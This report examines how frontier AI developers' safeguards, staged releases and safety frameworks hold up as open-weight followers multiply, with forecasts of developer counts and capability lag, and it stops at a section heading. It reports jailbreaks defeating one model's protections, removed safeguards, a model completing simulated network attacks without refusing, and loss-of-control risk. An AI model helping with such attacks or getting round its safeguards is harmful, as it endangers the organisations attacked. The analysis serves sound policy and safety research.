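# How frontier AI developers manage risk, and whether their measures still work as developers multiply

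## The measures developers use and why the number of developers matters

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide variety of tasks, at or near the highest capability of the day. To try to limit harm from their models, frontier developers train them to behave as intended, run filters that block dangerous requests, widen access to new models gradually, and publish policies that tie more capable models to stronger protections. These practices developed when only a few companies could build the strongest models. Other organisations now reach similar capabilities within months, and some let anyone download their models.

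In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code or a technique that turns a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). The aim was to give defenders a head start, so that they could use the capability before attackers could freely use an equivalent. Defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

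The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai thought the model was capable enough to justify withholding its weights, the trained parameters that determine its output, for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter them. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted this temporary restriction with the lasting practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of security exploits.

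The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The company also defended the release by arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. But in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, so the bypass rates deserve some caution. GLM-5.3's capability is less open to doubt, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

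From about the end of August, an attacker denied access to Mythos Preview could download GLM-5.3, which had similar skills. GLM-5.3 did not loosen Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview, but it is hard to say how much protection they still provided.

### Hosted and open-weight models, misuse and misalignment

Mythos Preview is a hosted model, which users can reach only through servers run by its developer or a partner. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights. A developer keeps more control over a hosted model, because the host can monitor requests, tighten the filters and close accounts. Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes this point in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but also says that open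 weights have benefits, including private hosting, tailoring to specific tasks and some kinds of safety research.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, which can cause harm even if nobody wishes it. The *International AI Safety Report* for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, classing cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control over AI as a malfunction.

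The number of developers affects misuse and misalignment differently. If one company's model refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can try another company's. But unintended aims belong to a particular model, so a developer that trains them out removes that source of harm regardless of what its competitors do.

### The main measures

In alignment work, developers try to make a model pursue the aims they intended. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *Second Key Update* that these ratings can be inconsistent or systematically flawed. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so alignment work helps guard against misuse too.

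A misuse classifier is a separate model or probe that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It backs up the model's own refusals, which users sometimes defeat with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A developer can rely on its classifier only where it controls the servers, because someone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, often starting with vetted users. Examples include Project Glasswing and the two weeks of access that Z.ai's security partners had to GLM-5.3.

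A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what it will do as its models grow more capable. It sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must run certain tests or add certain protections. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year.

Developers combine these measures because each one sometimes fails. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out from their own tests that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. They released the models with tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring.

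### From development to impact

Tracing an AI capability from its development to the harm it causes helps show what the measures have in common. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides that path into five stages. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

| Stage | What happens | In the phishing example | Measures just before this stage |
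|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer builds an AI capability | A company trains a new general-purpose model | Capability-modifying |
| Diffusion | Users gain access to the capability | The company releases the model | Capability-modifying |
| Use | Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm | A criminal automates phishing messages to a firm's staff | Adaptation (avoidance) |
| Initial harm | The use leads to a harmful event | The criminal gets into sensitive files | Adaptation (defence) |
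| Impact | Further damage follows | A foreign state buys an arms maker's files and copies a weapon | Adaptation (remedy) |

The chain also covers accidents, where a use has a worrying chance of causing harm that nobody intends. Some cases of lost control may have no user, so Bernardi and colleagues suggest "operation" as a more general word for the middle stage.

A capability-modifying measure changes which capabilities developers build or who can use them. Adaptation leaves both unchanged and reduces the resulting harm, for example by training staff to recognise phishing. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions to limit warming and adapting society to the warming that still occurs.

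All the developers' measures are at the top of the table. Alignment work comes before development because it shapes what the model will do. Staged release and misuse classifiers come before diffusion because they determine who gets access to which abilities. A safety framework is a rule for deciding when to apply the other measures, and it can govern training as well as release, so it has no single place in the table.

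These categories overlap in places. Bernardi and colleagues list research into making AI systems act as people wish among the defences against a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, so some alignment work counts as adaptation. They also recommend staged release partly because it gives society more time to adapt. Project Glasswing closely fits that description, because Anthropic restricted diffusion so that software companies could repair flaws, which is a defence further down the chain.

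Still, these measures share a weakness because of their position. If a capability reaches users through another developer, everything from use onwards can proceed as though the first developer had done nothing.

### Why capability-modifying measures weaken

Bernardi and colleagues, writing two years before Mythos Preview, start with the cost of training a model to a given level of ability, which better algorithms and hardware keep lowering. In 2022, one company claimed to have matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a tenth of its cost. As costs fall, more organisations can build a model of the same ability. A rule covering every model above a fixed level would therefore eventually apply to small firms and perhaps, later, to private citizens. Bernardi and colleagues think it would be both impractical and undesirable for governments to supervise so many people.

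A larger group of developers will also make more varied choices. Safeguards can make a product worse, and some developers leave them out. The French company Mistral, for example, released some weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine moderation themselves. Countries may also differ, with one requiring safeguards while another stays permissive. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), the US government used export controls in June 2026 to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos. Such an order cannot restrict access to a model that a company in Beijing offers for download.

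Careful developers can lose control of their models too. A small team that has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, and users can jailbreak a model without access to the weights. People can also steal or leak weights that a developer meant to keep private. Llama's weights appeared online one week after Meta made them available to researchers on request.

Jailbreaks and model theft would be problems even with only one developer. An attacker needs only one model, however, so more developers means more choice of targets: the attacker can jailbreak the model with the weakest safeguards or steal one from the developer with the weakest security.

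Events since 2024 have mostly gone the way the argument predicts. In November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found that it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model from June, at breaking into simulated corporate networks. On one small network, with ten attempts each, Kimi completed the full attack three times and Mythos 5 twice. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so nobody had to remove a safeguard or find a jailbreak, and each successful attack cost about $42, as Martin reports. The networks had no human defenders, so the results are weak evidence about the danger to a well-guarded company.

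Z.ai's conduct is partly evidence against the argument. Z.ai is a follower, a developer that reaches a capability after the first developer does, and it adopted a form of staged release, if only for two weeks. If every follower adopted the first developer's safeguards, the number of followers would matter much less. But some will not, and a single release without safeguards may be enough for misuse. Some may also be late to notice that safeguards are needed. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the later stages of training, although it had also deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

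Bernardi and colleagues also object that capability-modifying measures are blunt, however many developers there are. A filter that keeps virology from a would-be bioterrorist may also keep it from students and from scientists working on a disease.

### Rules for the relative frontier

Regulators could cover only the few strongest models at any time instead of every developer. That group can stay small no matter how cheap last year's models become. Bernardi and colleagues accept that measures aimed at relative performance may remain more feasible than measures tied to an absolute level, but they argue that relative measures would still need to be combined with adaptation.

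A model that can break into a network is still dangerous after a stronger one appears. Mythos 5 was at the frontier in June. By November, Kimi, an open-weight model, had matched it, and Anthropic had more capable models. A rule that covered only the strongest models in November might well have missed Kimi.

A rule for the relative frontier can give defenders time. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed systems on cyber tasks, and urged defenders with access to those closed systems to act within that window. Bernardi and colleagues had already proposed using the lag this way, arguing that defenders with frontier models could find and fix flaws faster than people with widely available models could exploit them.

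### What it means for a measure to still work

A company can judge a safeguard by how well it works on the company's own model, and by that standard Claude's resistance to simple attacks is a success. For everyone else, a safeguard still works only if it lowers total harm, not just harm from one company's model. Suppose a classifier blocks 95 of every 100 equally dangerous people who ask one model for help with an attack, and 80 of those 95 get the same help from a model they can download. Harm from the guarded model falls by 95%, but total harm falls by only 15%.

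A measure can also do better when judged by the wider standard. Once a company repairs a flaw with the help of Mythos Preview, users of GLM-5.3 can't exploit it either. But this benefit depends on repairs, which have been slow. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that, seven months into the Glasswing project, companies had fixed only 217 of the thousands of vulnerabilities reported.

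Restrictions also cause harm by this standard. If a small security team cannot get a tool, the attacks it would have prevented with that tool count toward the total. Z.ai emphasized this point, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

Nobody has yet measured the total well. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. The claim rested on how little seemed to have changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. It was followed by "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that included GitLab. Lambert largely stands by the claim and expects more incidents but no sudden break with the past, but is nervous about it and doubts whether "fine" was the right word. The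 disclosures cannot settle the matter, because attackers may already be using a published flaw or a defender may have found it first.

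## How to count frontier developers and measure how far behind the others are

The number of frontier developers depends on what one counts and the threshold one sets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the computing power behind them, keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. A FLOP is a single arithmetic calculation, and 10²⁵ is ten million billion billion. The list has 33 models from 12 organisations, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025.

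### What to count

Counting models suits a regulator that has to check each one. For most questions about safeguards, it is better to count developers, because each developer decides how to protect all of its models. If OpenAI refuses to help a criminal, the criminal gains little from OpenAI having eight large models instead of four, but could gain a lot from one more developer with weak filters.

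Neither count includes organisations that only build on someone else's model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, far more organisations can use its abilities than could have trained it.

The compute threshold for a frontier model can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP used in the EU's AI Act. A relative threshold covers models close to the largest training run so far, say within a factor of ten, so it rises as the leaders train larger models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number of models covered by each kind of threshold to 2028.

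A cutoff set relative to the most capable models misses developers whose models have older abilities that are still dangerous. It works better for new, untested abilities, because the developers to watch are then the few at the front.

Training compute is only a proxy for ability, used because it tends to rise with ability and is easier to measure. But better algorithms let later developers do more with the same compute, so a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2026 should be more capable than one from 2023. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Probably more organisations can match GPT-4 today than have ever used that much compute to train a model.

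The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch can calculate a model's compute if the developer publishes the size of the model and its training data, or the chips it used and for how long. Otherwise, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it. Epoch named another 22 models that might be above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the true total could be well over 33.

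Information is scarcest for frontier models. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that no company has published the training compute of the leading models, and that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. For almost all leading models of the past year, researchers could not make even a rough estimate.

### How Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models

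Kumar and Manning start with the total amount of compute available for AI and work down to individual models. They use data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 from Epoch's database of notable models.

Kumar and Manning begin by projecting how fast total compute will grow. Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year, while another analyst forecast that all AI compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. They gave the forecast three times the weight of the database figure, a choice they describe as subjective, and got about 4.1-fold a year.

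They then assume that 40% of the total goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and inference (running finished models). Estimates of this split vary widely, and one they cite puts training at 90% in 2024.

Finally, Kumar and Manning divide the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model in 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra. Models trained with at least a tenth of its compute used about 90% of that year's total, and models in the next tenfold band down used 8.6%. They assume this pattern continues, with each band getting roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute as the one below.

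To place the bands, they also need the size of the largest training run, which they assume uses between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. At most two developers could train a model that large if the share is 50%, and at most 20 could if it is 5%. The share has varied a lot, from 46% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 15% for Google's Minerva in 2022.

A computer program then draws models at random within each band until they use up the band's compute, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times. The table gives the median result, with the range of the middle 90% of runs in brackets.

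| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The absolute counts rise faster each year, while the median relative count stays between 14 and 16, largely because of the assumptions behind it. Suppose the largest run uses 16% of the year's training compute, which is around the centre of what Kumar and Manning assume, and models within a factor of ten of it use two-fifths as much compute on average. Together those models use 90% of the year's training compute, so there are about 0.90 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4) ≈ 14 of them. The calculation doesn't depend on total compute, so the count stays the same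 as total compute grows.

If the largest run's share fell to 5%, the same calculation would give 45 models. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to train at the largest scale, so they made small shares more likely than in their model of earlier years. But they used the same distribution of shares for every year from 2025 to 2028, so we cannot tell from their forecast whether the frontier will become more crowded over that period.

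When the method was run on 2020 to 2023, its 90% ranges contained every actual count. This is a fairly weak test, since the ranges were wide and the method's settings came from the same years. The median estimates were less accurate near the frontier. Developers released 19 models within a factor of ten of the largest in 2021 and 16 in 2022, while the median estimate was 9 for both years.

The database also leaves out models that are not notable, for example because few people cite or use them. This omission is more likely to make the forecasts for absolute thresholds too low than too high, especially as a fixed threshold falls further behind the frontier.

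### How the forecast compares with newer figures

Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026. But both projections extrapolate from Epoch's data, so they could share the same errors.

The largest known training run is slightly smaller than the median forecast implied. In Our World in Data's December 2026 overview of Epoch's data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, with a range from zero to five. Some models may already be above that level without showing up in the data, because about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones.

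Computing capacity also seems to be growing more slowly than the 4.1-fold a year that Kumar and Manning assumed. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Emberson measures the capacity of AI chips and Kumar and Manning project the compute that developers use. If total compute does grow more slowly, fewer models will cross the absolute thresholds by 2028.

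The 165 models in the forecast would come from 60 developers if each made 2.75 models, the average on Epoch's list. Even 60 is probably too many, because the forecast is a running total and the same companies add new models to it every year.

### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how more developers can reach a given ability without any of them catching the leader. Their model has two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce a model with performance

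*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *f*ₐ depends on the quality of the algorithms. Hardware and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys better performance every year.

Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that AI chips doubled the compute available per dollar about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 each year. That fits their figures for training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Rates for today's general-purpose models may differ.

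Rising efficiency makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also increases the performance that a given budget buys, which helps the leader as well (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and that efficiency triples every year.

| Years later | Cost of matching the first model | What the leader's $100 million now buys, at the original prices |
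|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |

After three years, a company with $3.7 million can match the original model. The leader, still spending $100 million, can train a model that would have cost $2.7 billion at the start.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the lag. If the leader's budget is *R* times a follower's, the follower can match the leader's model log *R* ÷ log 3 years later. A company with a third of the leader's budget needs one year, and a company with a tenth needs about 25 months. If the company with a tenth also doubles its budget every year, it needs about 15 months.

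Pilz and colleagues note that leaders have tended to increase their spending faster than others and may keep their best algorithms to themselves, which would widen the gap. They add that a ceiling on useful performance would narrow it. For example, software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task now improves results by almost nothing.

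They also distinguish performance, such as how well a model predicts text, from capabilities, such as solving programming problems. Performance rises smoothly, but a capability can appear suddenly. A developer slightly behind in performance could therefore lack a dangerous capability altogether, then gain it with one new model.

### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates of lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. That comparison matters most for misuse, but it is less informative about companies that catch up without releasing their weights.

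In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Raschka counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as high. Epoch AI has its own general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It also has a cybersecurity version, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the results in *The Epoch Brief*.

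AISI ran its own cyber tests for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve the easiest, while the hardest usually require an expert. AISI also had the models attack simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

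| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |
| Epoch AI | General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | Closed frontier | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
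| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Part of the spread is real, because a follower can be close in one field and far behind in another. Raschka estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 95 days behind in general ability. But it scored only 32.2% overall when the British and American governments' AI institutes tested its hacking skills in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. Open-weight models also trail by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, according to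 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The rest of the spread comes from method. Raschka measures the lag up to the day a model's weights are released. Mantell and Stewart give the age of the matching closed models in October, about a month and a half after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, Raschka's method would give GLM-5.3 a cyber lag of four to five months. Both methods are valid, and defenders can use the lag at release to see how long a new ability took to become freely available, and the later figure to see how far behind the best open-weight model is now. The later figure keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's, for example, had reached 93 days by 3 December.

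The measured gap also depends on which closed models are included. Raschka leaves out models that are not publicly available and finds a gap of 64 days in general ability. AISI's match between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 implies a gap of about five months in cyber ability.

Benchmarks can also mislead over longer periods. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so comparing all past models on a single set of benchmarks is a mistake. Once most new models get nearly full marks on an old test, it can no longer separate leaders from followers.

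Scores may also understate how far behind other developers are. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and designing research. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, but open-weight models struggled even with those.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap has narrowed most clearly in cyber. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months in July 2026. After testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". These estimates are based on only a few models, however, and AISI treats its results from simulated networks as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because there are fewer networks.

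The lag in general ability shows no steady trend. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, released in December 2026, was 175. Epoch AI once estimated the average lag at three months, and later estimated it at four months for early 2026.

Even if the lag stays constant, freely available models become more dangerous as the frontier advances. If open-weight models always trail by five months, then in five months anyone will be able to download a model that can do everything a leading model can do today.

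### Why the true lag is longer

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model appears in public or when testers get access to it, but its developer had the model before then. Google, for example, gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it publicly on 13 October.

Raschka notes that developers may have reached a released model's scores earlier with private models. If a company finishes training a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August, a published estimate would give a lag of four months, counted from the release, even though the ability had existed for seven.

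Developers behind the frontier also have unreleased models, so the gap between companies' internal models could be longer or shorter than the published one. But the time from when an ability first exists until anyone can download a model that has it can only be longer than the published lag. Defenders benefit from the extra months only if they can use the private model.

### What speeds followers up and what holds them back

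Followers are catching up in months, although by the earlier arithmetic a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would need one to two years. Either followers have more than a tenth of the leaders' budgets, or they have other help.

Distillation is one possible source of help. A follower sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without repeating it. Ordinary access to a hosted model can be enough, although the host can close accounts that seem to be collecting answers in bulk.

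Restricting access to a model delays distillation, because a company cannot copy answers from a model it cannot use. Copying alone is also unlikely to take a follower past the leader. A company that matches a new model in 64 days has had little time to collect that model's answers and train on them. It could still have learned from older models, but outsiders can rarely tell how much it learned that way.

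Published research lets followers use methods that someone else paid to discover. Open weights help them more, because a company can download a finished model and continue training it without paying for the original run. Pilz and colleagues make this point about leaders that release their weights, but followers that do so, such as Moonshot, also reduce the cost of catching up for every company behind them.

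Unequal access to compute, however, helps keep other developers behind. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Companies in China and elsewhere will find it hard to close that gap quickly. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but the companies and countries that can buy the most chips will still get most of the larger total.

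Even so, 10% of the world's compute may be enough to stay close. On Kumar and Manning's assumptions for 2026, 40% of all AI compute goes to training, and the largest run typically takes about 16% of that. The largest run would then use around 6% of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies could in principle match it, but only by pooling most of their compute, leaving little for research or serving customers. Publishing a model's weights reduces the compute they need for serving customers, because users can then run the model on their own hardware.

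Money and chips are not enough. Pilz and colleagues note that very large-scale training is a difficult engineering problem that takes skilled researchers. Compute therefore probably limits how many companies can lead more than it limits how many can follow a few months later.

### Is the frontier itself more crowded?

In October 2026 three companies were within three points of each other at the top of Epoch's general index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Google had only just caught up, since its Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. For comparison, the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026 was 8 points.

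Ranking developers by training compute gives a slightly different group. The seven models with the highest compute estimates in Our World in Data's overview all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence is probably due more to missing estimates than to the size of its models. Together, the two measures suggest a frontier of three to five companies, all American.

There is little sign that this group is growing. In Kumar and Manning's historical data, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest fell from 19 in 2021 to 11 in 2023. This is a count of models rather than companies, and the missing compute figures make it hard to extend to 2026. But Google, which returned to the top in October, is an established company that caught up rather than a new entrant.

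The growth behind the frontier is much clearer. No model had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2022. Four had by the end of 2023, 24 by the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025. Their developers included Mistral in France, Aramco in Saudi Arabia, and Huawei, ByteDance and Z.ai in China. So the number of developers is growing mainly among the followers. A handful of companies still decide how a new capability first reaches the public, but within months other developers can release it too, and they may choose to do so differently.

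## How to tell whether a measure weakens as developers multiply

Whether more followers weaken a measure depends on how the harm from one developer combines with the harm from others. Accidents, misuse, head starts and shared knowledge each follow a different rule, so each needs its own test. The calculations for the tests use made-up numbers for illustration and treat each developer's behaviour as fixed. Competition may also change that behaviour, which is the subject of several economic models of AI races.

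### Accidents add up

Suppose every developer has the same chance *p* of causing a serious accident in a given year, for example by losing control of a model. If the accidents are independent, the chance that all *n* developers avoid one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one accident is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2%, the total chance is 9.6% with five developers and 33% with twenty. To bring the total back to 9.6%, each of the twenty would have to cut its own chance by a factor of four, to about 0.5%.

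The test for a measure is how many developers it makes safer. If one of the five developers removes its own risk completely, the total falls by about a fifth, from 9.6% to 7.8%. If one of the twenty does so, the total falls only from 33% to 32%, because each developer's risk is a smaller share of the total.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this reasoning to states. Officials who fear falling behind a rival might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system, and the total risk grows if several powers do the same. If three powers each took a 10% risk, the combined risk would be 27%.

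The formula should include only developers whose models are capable enough to cause the accident in question. A company three years behind the frontier adds almost nothing to the risk from a new ability today, but it may add as much as any other developer once it catches up.

### Misusers choose the weakest model

The average strength of developers' safeguards is a poor guide to the risk of misuse. Suppose nine of ten developers block 99% of harmful requests and the tenth blocks 20%. The average is about 91%, but a criminal who can choose freely will go to the tenth developer and succeed four times in five. Raising the other nine to 99.9% would not change this criminal's chance of success, while raising the tenth to 60% would halve it.

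Each additional developer makes it more likely that at least one will have weak safeguards. If every developer independently has a 90% chance of adopting strong safeguards, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

The model with the weakest safeguards must also be capable enough to help. For some dangerous knowledge, this was already true more than a year ago. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

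Not all misusers look for the model with the weakest safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates sophisticated adversaries, who will look for a substitute if a developer refuses them, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. Suppose 80 of every 100 misusers try only a model that blocks 99% of their requests, while the other 20 find one that blocks 20%. About 17 of the 100 succeed, compared with 80 if they had all used the weaker model. The stronger safeguards are still worth having, but 16 of the 17 successes come through the weaker model.

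### A head start ends with the first follower

When a developer gives defenders early access to a new ability, the time they have depends on the fastest follower, which may be much faster than the average one. Suppose each follower takes 12 months on average to catch up, and its chance of doing so in the coming month is the same however long it has been trying (an exponential waiting time). If the followers' times are independent, their monthly rates add up, so the expected wait for the first of *n* followers is 12 ÷ *n* months. Defenders could then expect 3 months with four followers and 1 month with twelve, even though no follower would have become faster.

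Commey applies the same rule to the routes by which one attacker might get a substitute: building one, stealing one, distilling one, buying access through an intermediary, or waiting for a rival to release one. Poor security or a new reseller can therefore shorten a head start even if the number of developers stays the same.

Defenders benefit only if they finish protecting themselves before the first follower arrives. If a software company needs 3 months on average, and that time is also exponentially distributed, its chance of finishing first is 80% with one follower, 50% with four and 25% with twelve.

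Both assumptions probably overstate the effect of numbers. An exponential catch-up time allows a follower to catch up on the first day, which nobody can do. If every follower needs at least 2 months, and the rest of its catch-up time is exponential with an average of 10 months, then twelve followers leave defenders 2.8 months on average instead of 1. Followers also wait for the same things, such as a new generation of chips or a published method, so they may catch up at about the same time. The measured lag in general ability has not fallen steadily as developers have multiplied, although the simple formula implies that it should.

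If a second company guards its model well, its arrival also matters less. The head start lasts until attackers can use the ability, which may be some time after the second company has built it.

### Developers can copy knowledge

A safety method has to be invented only once, so if developers share the cost of inventing it, each pays less as their number grows. Suppose a better training method costs $20 million to invent and $1 million for each developer to adopt. If the inventor publishes it and all the developers split the invention cost equally, five developers pay $5 million each and twenty pay $2 million each.

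The benefit still depends on adoption. If the method halves a developer's chance of an accident from 2% to 1%, and all twenty use it, the total risk falls from 33% to 18%. If only fifteen use it, the total risk falls to 22%, which is roughly three-quarters of the benefit. Partial adoption is much less useful for a filter against misuse, because people who want to misuse a model can go to one of the five developers without the filter.

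Adopting a method can also slow a developer down, so a developer that expects to lose customers to a faster rival may decline one it could easily afford.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

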